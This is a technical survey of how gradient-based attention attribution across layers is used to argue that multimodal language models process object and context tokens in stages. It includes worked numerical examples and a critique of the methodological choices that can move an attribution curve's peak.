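# Layer-wise attribution to context and object tokens as evidence of staged processing in multimodal models

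## Context tokens, object tokens and the claim that a model works in stages

A multimodal language model accepts pictures as well as text. It splits its input into small units called tokens, represents each as a vector, and passes the vectors through a few dozen layers before it produces the first word of an answer. Because the layers run in a fixed order, it makes sense to ask whether the model also works in stages. For example, when it is given a question about an object in a picture and a text about that object, it might find the object first and use the text afterwards.

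Researchers use attribution to test whether a model works in stages. At each layer, they compute how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds to attention on one group of tokens, such as those that carry the object or those that carry its context, and they plot the scores against depth. When the scores for two groups peak at different layers, researchers often infer that the model handles one kind of information first and another later, and that the later step uses the result of the earlier one. Whether the curves support this inference depends on how the models are built and on what "context" and "stages" mean.

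### From the picture to the answer position

Most current models combine an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a feature vector. The projector converts these vectors to the size the language model uses for words. The resulting visual tokens, each standing for one patch or region, join the text tokens in a single sequence. The language model, a decoder that produces text one token at a time, then processes this sequence. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024) describes a small open model whose projector is a single linear layer and whose encoder turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 visual tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model family in which a two-layer projector merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token.

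Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic inside the decoder. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds two terms to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of attention and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention. Attention has several heads that work in parallel. For each position, each head computes weights over the positions that position can attend to, which sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of those positions' content. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position of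 the prompt, called the answer position, into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Anything in the picture that affects the first word of the answer must therefore reach the answer position through attention, either directly or through other positions.

Attention in layer $\ell$ operates on the output of layer $\ell-1$, so each hop takes at least one layer. But layers add to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so layer 25 may still be able to read something that layer 5 wrote. A model can therefore read a piece of information many layers after computing it.

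Layer depth is harder still to interpret in some recent models, because they add visual features at several layers. Qwen3-VL, which uses a variant of an earlier design called DeepStack, adds them to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, then fed the original and recoloured versions to different entry points. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the deeper entry points received the new colour, and 5% changed when only the ordinary input did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, recolouring only the ordinary input changed 65 to 74% of answers, while recolouring only the deeper inputs changed none. A rise in an attribution curve over the first few layers may therefore mean only that the model has just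 received more visual features. Both designs stop adding features by the fourth layer, so this problem affects only the early layers.

Layers in the same model can also use different kinds of attention. Gemma 3 alternates five layers that attend only within a sliding window with one that attends to everything (Gu, Sie and colleagues, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) reports text-to-image attention in the newer Qwen3.5 at "full-attention" layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, presumably because the layers between them have no ordinary attention to measure. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) finds that attention in Gemma picks out the relevant part of the picture well only at every few layers, probably because of the alternation. If so, a peak in such a model partly reflects which layers can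 attend to distant tokens at all.

### What the causal mask lets through

A decoder normally has a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In most current models the visual tokens come before the question, so Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Encoded but Unused* that those tokens hold only information from the image. They are the same whatever the question is. Text that follows the image can attend to the visual tokens in every layer and take in information from them, so the model has to select what is relevant to the question at text positions.

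Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured this on Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing the hidden states of visual tokens with those the model computes from the image alone. With the question after the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and the small shortfall from 1 came from a system message that precedes the image. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and similarity fell to 0.62 in the most affected patches. They then blocked the answer position's direct attention to the image at all 36 layers. With the question last, this did not change accuracy on 250 yes/no pairs, while blocking direct attention to the question lowered it by 5.6 percentage points. The question tokens had probably already taken up the image information needed for the answer, although the experiment did not block that indirect route to check. With the question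 first, blocking direct attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, while blocking direct attention to the question did not lower it.

A depth curve computed only from the answer position's attention to visual tokens will miss any visual information that reaches the answer position through the question tokens.

The causal mask also gives visual tokens unequal access to the image. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) points out that the decoder receives these tokens in reading order, so the top-left token can attend to no other part of the image, while the bottom-right token can attend to all of it. The image encoder has usually mixed the patches beforehand, which softens the effect. Some models use other masks. In Gemma 3, visual tokens attend to one another in both directions but not to a later question. PaliGemma removes the mask over both the image and the prompt, so that image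 tokens can "lookahead" at the task, and the encoder of T5Gemma 2, a relative of Gemma 3, does the same. Visual tokens in PaliGemma and T5Gemma 2 can therefore change to suit the question, so a finding about where a causally masked model picks out the relevant object may not apply to them.

### A sphere, a cube and two sentences

The running example here is a task from *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, by Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi. The picture shows a green sphere and a red cube. The text reads: "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." The model must say which item the sphere contains. The letters are random, and the shapes appear only in the picture and the items only in the text, so a model can only answer by combining the two.

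The object tokens here are the word "sphere" in the question and the visual tokens that cover the sphere. In the model that Saravanan and colleagues used, those visual tokens form a five-by-five block in each of two crops. The context tokens are the tokens of the two sentences. The prompt ends with "The sphere contains item", so the answer position is that final "item", and the correct-answer probability is the probability of "P" at that position.

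If the picture comes first, a model could look up the answer. The position of the word "sphere" would attend to the sphere's visual tokens and take up the colour green. In a deeper layer, that position or the answer position would use "green" to find the matching sentence and copy P from it. The search through the text can't start until the colour is available.

Alternatively, the model could bind each item to its object while it reads the sentences. The words "green object" come after the picture, so they can attend to the sphere's visual tokens before any question is asked. The model would attach the same label to the sphere, to "green object" and to "item P". To answer, it would find the item whose label matches the sphere's, without using the colour again. Saravanan and colleagues argue for this account based on experiments in which they swapped the internal vectors of objects, colours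 and items. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar process, in which attention heads, mostly in layers 15 to 17, attend from the words describing an object in a caption to that object's visual tokens, apparently to retrieve a marker of its position.

("While it reads" is about position in the sequence rather than time. All positions of the prompt go through layer 1 before any goes through layer 2, and binding takes up layers just as look-up does.)

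Both accounts can produce the same curves. Look-up predicts that the object tokens matter in lower layers and the two sentences in higher ones. Under binding, the sphere's visual tokens also matter early, while labels form and match, and the token "P" must still pass its letter to the answer position near the end, so a late peak for the text fits either account. Changing the colour after any labels have formed would distinguish them, because it should alter the answer under look-up but not under binding.

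### Three things that go by the name of context

In the sphere task, "context" means an accompanying text. Elsewhere in this literature the word has rather different meanings, and the question of whether a model works in stages changes depending on which one is used.

Context can mean the surrounding scene. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) studies how models refer to objects that fit the scene around them or violate it. Context and object tokens are then both visual, so researchers have to separate them by location, typically with a box around the object. This separation is imperfect because the image encoder has already mixed information between neighbouring patches, and Du and colleagues warn that tokens inside the box can carry information from outside it. The question is whether the decoder uses the scene before it identifies the object, although some information about the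 scene has reached the object tokens before the decoder's first layer.

"Context" can also mean worked examples in the prompt that show the model what to do. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) includes a case where the task in the examples is to find the odd one out by shape. The model appears to have recognised the task, but it answered wrongly, attending to a triangle in the new picture when the odd one out was a square. Here the context supplies a rule rather than a fact, and a model working in stages would work out the rule first and then apply it to the object. The examples also contain pictures, so the term "object tokens" needs a qualifier to show which picture's objects it refers to.

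*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) uses "context tokens" still more broadly, to mean the entire prompt (system message, picture and question). A curve for context in that sense includes the object, so it can't be contrasted with a curve for the object.

### Three claims in one

"The model works in stages" can stand for claims of quite different strength. Much of the literature uses these claims interchangeably, so I will give each one a name.

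The weakest claim, the peak claim, is that sensitivity to the two groups of tokens peaks at different depths. In the sphere task, for example, the probability of the correct answer might respond most to attention on the object tokens at layer 12 and to attention on the two sentences at layer 20 (these layer numbers are invented).

The use claim adds that the model draws on each group's information at those depths. If so, blocking attention to the sphere around layer 12 should harm the answer, and blocking it far from there should have much less effect. A peak does not guarantee this. In Abhinandan and colleagues' experiments, when the question came last, the answer position gave the image up to 9.4% of its attention on a related set of questions, yet blocking that attention had no effect on accuracy. A gradient is more directly related to the answer than a raw attention weight is, but it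 measures the response to a very small change, whereas removing a token is a large one.

To most readers, "stages" suggests the dependence claim, that the later step needs the earlier step's result. In the look-up account, if someone changed "green" to "red" just after the model had read the sphere's colour, the search through the text should return I instead of P. A model can use the picture and the text at different depths without this dependence. If the text also stated directly that the sphere contains item P, the model might use the picture at one depth and that sentence at another, each adding to the score for P, with neither step needing the other's result. A dependent step must be at least one layer deeper than the step it relies on, but a difference in depth does not establish dependence.

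Published interpretations of attention tend to make claims further up this scale than their evidence supports. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that early layers attend mostly to text and deeper ones increasingly to the image, and describes this as a "sequential transition from linguistic parsing to visual grounding". *PixelRefer* (2025) infers a "hierarchical processing strategy" from attention that is spread widely in early layers and narrows later, although the answer tokens attend more to the object than to the whole picture at every depth. Neither observation alone supports more than the peak claim. The best-known staged account, by Zhang and colleagues, has firmer support because it uses attention knockout, which blocks attention at chosen layers and measures the change in the answer. In their account, the lower layers transfer general information about the picture to the question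 tokens, the middle layers transfer information about the relevant objects to the same tokens, and the higher layers pass the result to the answer position. The model would therefore be using the picture in the same layers where *Seeing but Not Believing* finds attention mostly on text. The two findings need not contradict each other, since attention weights and knockout measure different things, but they show how much the stages identified can depend on the method.

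Information can be present at a layer without being reflected in the model's answer. Veikherman and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from hidden states, to detect whether a model's visual tokens held the evidence for the correct answer. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of one LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's.

### Layers and generated tokens

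"First" and "later" can refer to the order of words in the answer as well as the order of layers. A model makes a full pass through its layers for each token it generates, and every new token can attend to those already written. The notation in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* distinguishes the two orders by giving each attention weight separate indices for the layer and the decoding step. A depth curve for the answer position varies the layer while holding the decoding step fixed.

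Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, instead average attention over all layers and follow it from one generated token to the next. Their models had to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated maths puzzle. Attention to the picture peaked at the fruit's name and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. When the instruction reversed the order of the tasks, the peaks reversed too. Blocking the picture while LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote the fruit's name cut its accuracy from 64.9% to 15.0%, but blocking it during the words leading up to the name did not reduce accuracy. This is good evidence that the model uses the picture at particular moments in the answer. It doesn't show which layers are involved, and the order of the peaks came from the instruction.

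The same experiments show why indirect routes matter here too. When Gupta and colleagues blocked only the current token's attention to the image, accuracy fell to 33.4% rather than 15.0%. The tokens between the image and the current token had evidently taken up some of the image information and passed it on.

In the sphere task the answer is a single letter, so any stages must fit into one pass through the layers. If the model instead writes "The sphere is green, and the green object contains item P", it does the look-up in the text, where later tokens can attend to the token "green". We could learn little from a depth curve for the P at the end of that sentence about how the same model finds the letter when it has to answer immediately.

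## How the gradient score is computed

A depth curve plots one number per layer for each group of tokens, and all of these numbers come from one calculation. After the model has processed the prompt, backpropagation computes the derivative of the correct-answer probability with respect to every attention weight in every layer. Training also uses backpropagation to compute gradients, but here the model does not change. Researchers then reduce many millions of derivatives to a few curves, and published versions differ mostly in how they do this.

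### The attention gradient

Let $A^{\ell k}_{qj}$ be the weight that position $q$ gives to token $j$ in head $k$ of layer $\ell$. Each token supplies a value vector, which the head's output matrix projects to the size of the residual stream. Call the projected value $u^{\ell k}_j$. The attention output that the layer adds at position $q$ is then

$$a_q^{\ell} = \sum_k \sum_{j \le q} A^{\ell k}_{qj}\, u^{\ell k}_j$$

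Raising one weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ moves this output by $\varepsilon u^{\ell k}_j$. Let $p$ be the correct-answer probability, and let $d_q^{\ell} = \partial p / \partial a_q^{\ell}$ be the downstream gradient at $q$, the direction in which a small change there would raise $p$ fastest. The attention gradient is the dot product of the two:

$$G^{\ell k}_{qj} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial A^{\ell k}_{qj}} = d_q^{\ell} \cdot u^{\ell k}_j$$

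In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same expression for a single head, with the training loss in place of $p$. This reverses the sign, so a positive value in their version means that more attention would make the answer worse.

The attention weight on token $j$ is not a factor in this product, so a token can have a large gradient even when its attention weight is close to zero. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight gives gradient-weighted attention, $A^{\ell k}_{qj} G^{\ell k}_{qj}$, which estimates to first order how much the head's current attention to the token adds to $p$.

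Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and the only possible answers are P and I. The model applies the logistic function to a two-way logit (the score for P minus the score for I) to get $p$, the probability of P. At the answer position, the head gives weight 0.6 to a context token and 0.4 to an object token. Per unit of attention, the context token adds 1 to the logit and the object token adds 3. The logit is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3 = 1.8$, so $p \approx 0.858$. The slope of the logistic function at that point is $p(1-p) \approx 0.122$, and multiplying each token's per-unit contribution by this slope gives the raw gradients.

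| Quantity | Context token | Object token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Contribution to the logit per unit of attention | 1 | 3 |
| Raw gradient of $p$ | 0.122 | 0.365 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| Gradient before the softmax | −0.058 | +0.058 |
| $p$ after deletion, other weight unchanged | 0.769 | 0.646 |
| $p$ after deletion, other weight raised to 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 |

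The object token receives less attention but has the higher score, whether or not the gradient is weighted.

### What the softmax rules out

The raw gradient describes a change in one weight with all the others held fixed. No head can make such a change, because the softmax function that produces the weights forces them to sum to one. What a head can change is the score $s_j$ that each token has before the softmax. Agarwal and colleagues work out the derivative with respect to that score, and *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) states the same identity for any layer, head and row. For the correct-answer probability, and for one row of one head, it is

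$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s_j} = A_j \Big( G_j - \sum_i A_i G_i \Big)$$

The term in brackets is a token's gradient minus the attention-weighted average over all tokens. In the example, the average is 0.219. The context token's 0.122 is below it and the object token's 0.365 is above it, so their gradients before the softmax are −0.058 and +0.058. The context token's gradient becomes negative, even though the token supports the answer P, because it supports P less strongly than the object token does and any extra attention it receives is taken from the object token.

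The two kinds of gradient correspond to two ways of deleting a token. If an experimenter sets the context weight to zero and leaves the object weight at 0.4, the logit falls by the context token's full contribution of 0.6, and $p$ drops to 0.769. If the softmax redistributes the freed attention, the object token gets weight 1, the logit rises to 3, and $p$ rises to 0.953. A researcher could therefore compute a positive gradient-weighted score for the context, delete the context to check it, and find that the answer improves, even though both steps were done correctly.

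Published accounts of attention interventions differ on renormalisation. In *Label Words are Anchors*, a study of how text models use worked examples, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe setting chosen entries of the attention matrix to zero and mention no renormalisation. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) doubled or halved the attention on visual tokens and then rescaled each row to sum to one, so more attention to the picture meant less to the text.

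The constraint can also reverse a ranking. Suppose both tokens contributed 5 more to the logit, 6 and 8 instead of 1 and 3, and something elsewhere in the model subtracted 5. Because the weights sum to one, the logit would be the same as before for every possible split of attention. Yet the gradient-weighted scores would become 0.438 for the context and 0.390 for the object, putting the context ahead. Any component shared by all the value vectors in a head has this effect on the scores after the softmax. The gradient before the softmax is unaffected, because subtracting the average removes the shared part.

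However, that gradient can be small even when a head attends strongly to a token. *Echo* (2026) proves that highly concentrated attention suppresses the gradient that flows back through the softmax to the query. If the example head gave 0.999 of its attention to the object token, the logit's derivative with respect to that token's score would be only about 0.002, and the head would look unresponsive. Gradient-weighted attention avoids this problem because it uses the derivative with respect to the weights after the softmax, but the shared component can still affect it.

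### Why an early layer's score includes the later layers

The downstream gradient $d_q^{\ell}$ accounts for everything that happens between layer $\ell$ and the answer. In the sphere task, for example, suppose the word "sphere" attends to one of the sphere's visual tokens with weight 0.5 at layer 10, and the answer position attends to the word "sphere" with weight 0.5 at layer 18. If the visual token's information would add 1 to the logit when passed on in full, it adds $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ through this chain.

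The gradient of the logit at layer 10 is 0.5, because layer 18 passes on half of what it receives, so the gradient-weighted score is 0.25. The gradient at layer 18 is also 0.5, because the word holds half of the original information, and the score is again 0.25. Each score counts the whole contribution, so the two add up to twice the effect they describe. A depth curve therefore does not show how much of the answer each layer accounts for. The score at layer 10 would also fall to zero if the answer position stopped attending to "sphere" at layer 18, even though layer 10's own computation would be unchanged.

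In a full model the number of routes is enormous. Writing $J^m$ for the effect of a small change as it passes through layer $m$, and $L$ for the last layer, the effect of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ on the final one is

$$\frac{\partial h^{L}}{\partial h^{\ell}} = (I + J^{L})(I + J^{L-1}) \cdots (I + J^{\ell+1})$$

In each bracket, the change either skips the layer along the residual stream or goes through it, so multiplying out gives $2^{L-\ell}$ terms, one for each route. In a 36-layer model, that is 65,536 for layer 20 and about 34 billion for layer 1. Some routes run through later attention patterns, since a changed vector also changes where later layers attend. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) notes that raw gradients fluctuate strongly across layers, which may be partly because the terms can reinforce one another or cancel.

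One remedy is to leave the later layers out. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) apply the model's output layer to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ (the logit lens) and differentiate the resulting logit with respect to the attention in the same layer, so paths through later layers can't affect the score. But in the chain above, the visual token would score zero at layer 10, because its information has reached only the word "sphere" and not the position from which the logit is computed. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) also leave out the later layers, but for BERT, an older text encoder. They trained a separate classifier on each layer's hidden states and used the gradient of the probability it gave to the correct label. This score describes what a classifier can extract at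 that layer, whether or not the model goes on to use it.

### From derivatives to a curve

For a token group $T$ and a set of receiving positions $R$, most layer-wise scores are versions of

$$S^{\ell}(T) = \sum_{q \in R} \sum_{j \in T} \phi\Big( \sum_k A^{\ell k}_{qj}\, G^{\ell k}_{qj} \Big)$$

where $\phi$ is a rule for handling signs. Some of the choices hidden in this formula only stretch a curve, while others can move its peak.

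Dropping the attention weight $A$ from the score can change the layer at which it peaks. Suppose attention to the sphere's visual tokens would help most at layer 8, but the answer position hardly attends to them before layer 15. A raw-gradient curve could then peak at layer 8 and a gradient-weighted attention curve at layer 15. Bousselham and colleagues build their heat maps from raw gradients. Most of the other methods here multiply the gradient by the attention weight. This product is closer to the claim that the model uses the tokens, because it depends on how much the model attends to them.

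The sign rule can also move a peak. Wang and colleagues sum the scores across heads and then take the absolute value, and *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) uses the same formula. *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) takes the absolute value of each head first. Wang and colleagues found quite similar results with either order, but that may not hold elsewhere. If two heads score the same token +0.10 and −0.10, summing first yields 0 and taking absolute values first yields 0.20. Keeping only positive values and averaging over the two heads yields 0.05.

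In the sphere task, the sentence "The red object contains item I" probably pushes the answer away from P. Taking absolute values makes this push raise the context curve just as a helpful sentence would, and taking only the positive part removes it. In a signed sum, it offsets the push from the green sentence, so the context curve may look flat at a layer where the model is using both sentences heavily. Mohebbi and colleagues chose a signed score because absolute gradients show how sensitive the output is to a token but not in which direction the token pushes it. Random fluctuations also cancel in a signed sum, but they add up with absolute values or positive parts, so a group of several hundred visual tokens can get a large score from noise alone.

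Group size also affects how groups compare when token scores are summed rather than averaged. The sphere covers 50 visual tokens, whereas the word "sphere" may be a single token. If each visual token scored 0.002 and the word scored 0.05, the sums would be 0.10 and 0.05, and the picture would seem twice as important as the word. The means would be 0.002 and 0.05, and the word would seem 25 times as important as the picture. For a group of fixed size, switching from sum to mean divides the whole curve by a constant, so the peak stays at the same layer, but the layer at which two groups' curves cross changes. A claim that a model "switches from image to text at layer 14" can therefore depend solely on whether scores are summed or averaged.

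Wang and colleagues average the gradients in each group of tokens. To compare a head's response to the picture with its response to the text, Bousselham and colleagues use the single largest gradient for each, since an average would favour objects that fill more of the picture. Taking the maximum can change the layer at which the score peaks, because one token may have a large gradient at a layer where the rest of its group has gradients near zero. The maximum also tends to be higher for a group of several hundred noisy values than for a group of ten.

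### Probability, logit and saturation

In the two-token example, every gradient of $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$. Suppose another part of the model has already computed the answer and adds 6 to the logit. The logit is now 7.8 and $p$ about 0.9996, so the factor falls from 0.122 to 0.0004. Every gradient shrinks about 300-fold, even though the head still attends to the same tokens and still adds 1.8 to the logit. This is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as the flattening of a model's output around the input.

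The gradient of $\log p$ also shrinks when the model is confident, because it contains the factor $1-p$, which falls about 350-fold in the same case. Wang and colleagues differentiate the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ for the correct label. Only the gradients of the logit difference stay at 1 and 3.

For a single prompt, saturation does not move the peak, because the same factor multiplies every layer, but it can move the peak of an average over prompts. If the logit fell by 6 instead, $p$ would be about 0.015. The probability gradient would be 8 times smaller than in the original example, and the gradient of $\log p$ would be 7 times larger. An average of probability gradients therefore gives most weight to prompts on which the model is undecided, and an average of log-probability gradients gives most weight to those it gets badly wrong. Averaging gradients of logit differences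 adds no such weighting. If a model processes easy and hard pictures at different depths, the three averages can peak at different layers for the same model and prompts.

Shen uses the logit of the chosen token alone, without subtracting another token's logit. Adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a token that raises P and I equally would score highly without changing their relative probability. Taking the difference between two logits removes this shared increase but ignores every answer except the two compared.

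### Which positions receive the information

A curve for the answer position alone uses one row of each attention matrix. The curve is easy to interpret, but it misses whatever reaches the answer position through the question tokens.

Including every receiving position restores the indirect routes but also adds many other token pairs. Under a causal mask, 256 visual tokens form 32,896 pairs among themselves and only 256 with the answer position, so a pooled score for visual tokens may mostly reflect exchanges between those tokens. The balance also changes with depth, because in the last layer only the answer position's row can affect the answer and all other gradients are exactly zero.

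Wang and colleagues computed three scores: one for the flow from the text of the worked examples to the label words that follow it, one for the flow from the label words to the final position, and one for all remaining pairs of tokens. This let them measure separately when information gathers at the label words and when it moves to the final position, which a single pooled score would have obscured.

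The same separation would be useful in the sphere task. The sphere's visual tokens should matter to the word "sphere" in the question under look-up, but to the words "green object" in the text before the question under binding. These words occupy different rows of the attention matrix, so they could have separate curves. A high score for "green object" would favour binding, though it would not show what information those words had taken from the picture.

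The receiving position and the target of the derivative are separate choices. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, make maps for each word of a question about a chart, but they differentiate the sum of the highest logits at all positions. A map for the word "Japan" therefore reflects the model's predictions from that word onwards, including those for the rest of the question. The map may fairly represent what information the model uses at that word, but it gives little information about the correct answer in particular.

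### Putting layers on one scale

Because gradients differ in size from layer to layer, researchers often rescale them before comparing layers. Wang and colleagues plot the relative sizes of their three scores within each layer. Rescaling can move a peak by many layers. If the object's score is 0.02 out of a total of 0.03 at layer 2 and 0.20 out of 0.50 at layer 20, its share peaks at layer 2 but its absolute score peaks at layer 20.

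Shen's method multiplies each layer's gradient size by a prior that grows exponentially with depth, to emphasise deeper layers. With an illustrative growth rate of 0.1 per layer, the prior alone would give layer 30 about 7.4 times the weight of layer 10. Favouring deep layers may be reasonable in Shen's application, which uses the weights to build a single heat map. In a plot of gradient scores against depth, however, the prior would help create the late peak that the plot is meant to detect.

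### Propagating relevance across layers

Methods that produce one map for the whole model have a different aim. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, set out the version that later work on multimodal models has most often adapted. For each layer they take the gradient-weighted attention of each head, remove the negative values and average over the $H$ heads:

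$$\bar{A}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_k \big( A^{\ell k} \odot G^{\ell k} \big)^{+}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $G$ is the gradient of the model's output for the chosen class. A relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, since at first each token contains only itself. At each layer, from the first to the last, they update it by

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{\ell} R$$

The scores are the row of the final layer's relevance matrix for the token that the model uses for classification, which in a decoder is the answer position. With two layers, the matrix is $I + \bar{A}^1 + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^2 \bar{A}^1$. The last term contains the indirect routes, so the sphere's visual tokens can receive relevance even if the answer position never attends to them directly.

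The earlier *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) replaced the attention weight with a more elaborate relevance score, computed by passing the output backwards through every layer while keeping its total constant. Both methods improve on attention rollout, which multiplies average attention matrices without using gradients. Rollout therefore gives the same map for why the model said P as for why it did not say I.

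The size of an indirect term is hard to interpret. In the chain from the visual token through "sphere" to the answer position, the true contribution was 0.25. With the logit as target, the gradient-weighted score at each of the two layers was also 0.25, and propagation multiplies these scores to give 0.0625. The product includes both layers' weights twice because each gradient already included the other layer's weight. A direct connection contributing 0.25 would keep its full value, so propagation can understate information that travels through intermediate tokens.

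Propagation also does not give a depth curve with a peak, because every term added to $R$ is zero or positive, so the relevance of a token group can only rise or stay level from one layer to the next. Layer-by-layer scores can show how attribution varies with depth, but they do not separate the routes that propagation traces.

### Integrated gradients

Saturation is the problem that integrated gradients address. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that $x$ is irrelevant, although the output would be 0 without it. Their solution is to average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

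$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

For the flat function, with 0 as baseline, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution to $x$ is 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the function's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

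Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply this to the attention weights of one layer at a time. They scale all the layer's weights together from zero to their actual values in 20 steps and average the gradients over those steps. Ordinary gradient-weighted attention uses only the gradient at the actual values. Doing this averaging for every layer of a 36-layer model would take 720 gradient calculations per prompt instead of one.

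In the two-token example, the integrated scores are 0.119 for the context and 0.239 for the object. They sum to 0.358, the difference between the actual probability of 0.858 and the probability of 0.5 when the head attends to nothing. If the head's contributions were five times as large, the logit would be 9 and the gradient-weighted scores would sum to only 0.001, but the integrated scores would sum to 0.500.

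The method helps much less when the saturation comes from elsewhere. If another part of the model adds 6 to the logit, the probability is already 0.9975 with this head switched off. The integrated scores then sum to 0.002, about 1/170 of the earlier total. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026), a paper on wearable sensors, notes more generally that the zero-attention baseline is not neutral, because other heads and the residual stream remain active. The small score is accurate for a researcher who wants to know how much removing this head would change the answer. But the head still finds the object, so a depth curve that omitted it would misrepresent where in the model that happens.

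Scaling all the weights towards zero also breaks the softmax constraint, because each row then sums to less than one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) avoids this in a related problem, explaining where a single attention weight comes from. It scales the scores before the softmax, so the path starts from equal attention to every token and the weights in each row always sum to one. In the two-token example, such a path would start with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which give a logit of 2 and a $p$ of 0.881, and $p$ would fall to 0.858 by the end. Compared with equal attention, the head's extra weight on the context slightly lowers the probability of the correct answer, even though both tokens support that answer.

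## What attention and gradient curves show across the layers

No known study takes the gradient of the correct-answer probability with respect to attention at each layer and scores context and object tokens separately. Some studies compute gradient scores at every layer but group the tokens into picture, question and system message. Others separate an object from the rest of the picture but measure only attention. The attribution evidence on staged processing therefore comes from these two kinds of studies.

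### Gradients for the picture, the question and the system message

*Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (2025) has the closest published measure to layer-wise attribution to context and object tokens. At each layer, it computes gradient-weighted attention with the task loss as the target, averages over heads, and measures how much flows to other tokens from the system message, the image and the instruction. For question answering, the measure differs mainly in using these three groups instead of context and object tokens.

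Dividing tokens into instruction and image is very different from dividing them into context and object. In the sphere task, the two sentences and the word "sphere" would all count as instruction, and the visual tokens of the sphere and the cube would both count as image. A peak for the instruction could therefore come from the context or from the object.

*Lifting the Veil* finds that image tokens have a comparatively small effect on the prediction, and suggests that much of the information in the image is redundant. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) computes a very similar score on 500 samples from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image. It also finds low scores for image tokens, and abnormally high scores for the system prompt, and infers that the model's use of the image is impaired.

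The low scores for image tokens may simply result from averaging. *Not All Tokens* divides each group's total by its number of token pairs, which lowers the scores of large groups such as image tokens. The mean will be especially low if a few image tokens have most of the influence and the rest are irrelevant to the question.

Influence seems to be concentrated in a subset of the visual tokens. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked models to name the main object in a picture and traced which visual tokens contributed to the answer. Only some of the tokens in the object's region contributed, along with a few from the background. If this holds for other questions, a curve averaged over the whole picture mostly describes tokens that the answer doesn't depend on.

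*Nüwa* (2026), a paper on discarding visual tokens to save computation, compares attention with gradient-weighted scores. Attention from the final token to the visual tokens shows an early phase and a middle phase. The gradient-weighted scores also show that tasks diverge in the middle layers, with visual grounding (locating an object from a description) relying more on the visual tokens. *Nüwa* concludes that early processing is independent of the task and that middle layers are specific to it. This is some reason to prefer gradients when comparing tasks, though the comparison still groups all the visual tokens together.

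### Gradients that end up in a heat map

Two of the gradient methods from the previous section already compute most of the values needed to plot a depth curve, but they combine the layers into a single map of the image.

Bousselham and colleagues compare each attention head's largest gradients for picture and text, and give the head weight only if the picture gradient is larger. They sum over layers and test whether the resulting map covers the objects in a photograph. They don't plot the two gradients against depth, which would give curves for picture and text. Those would not be context and object curves, because the paper uses "context tokens" to mean the words of the prompt.

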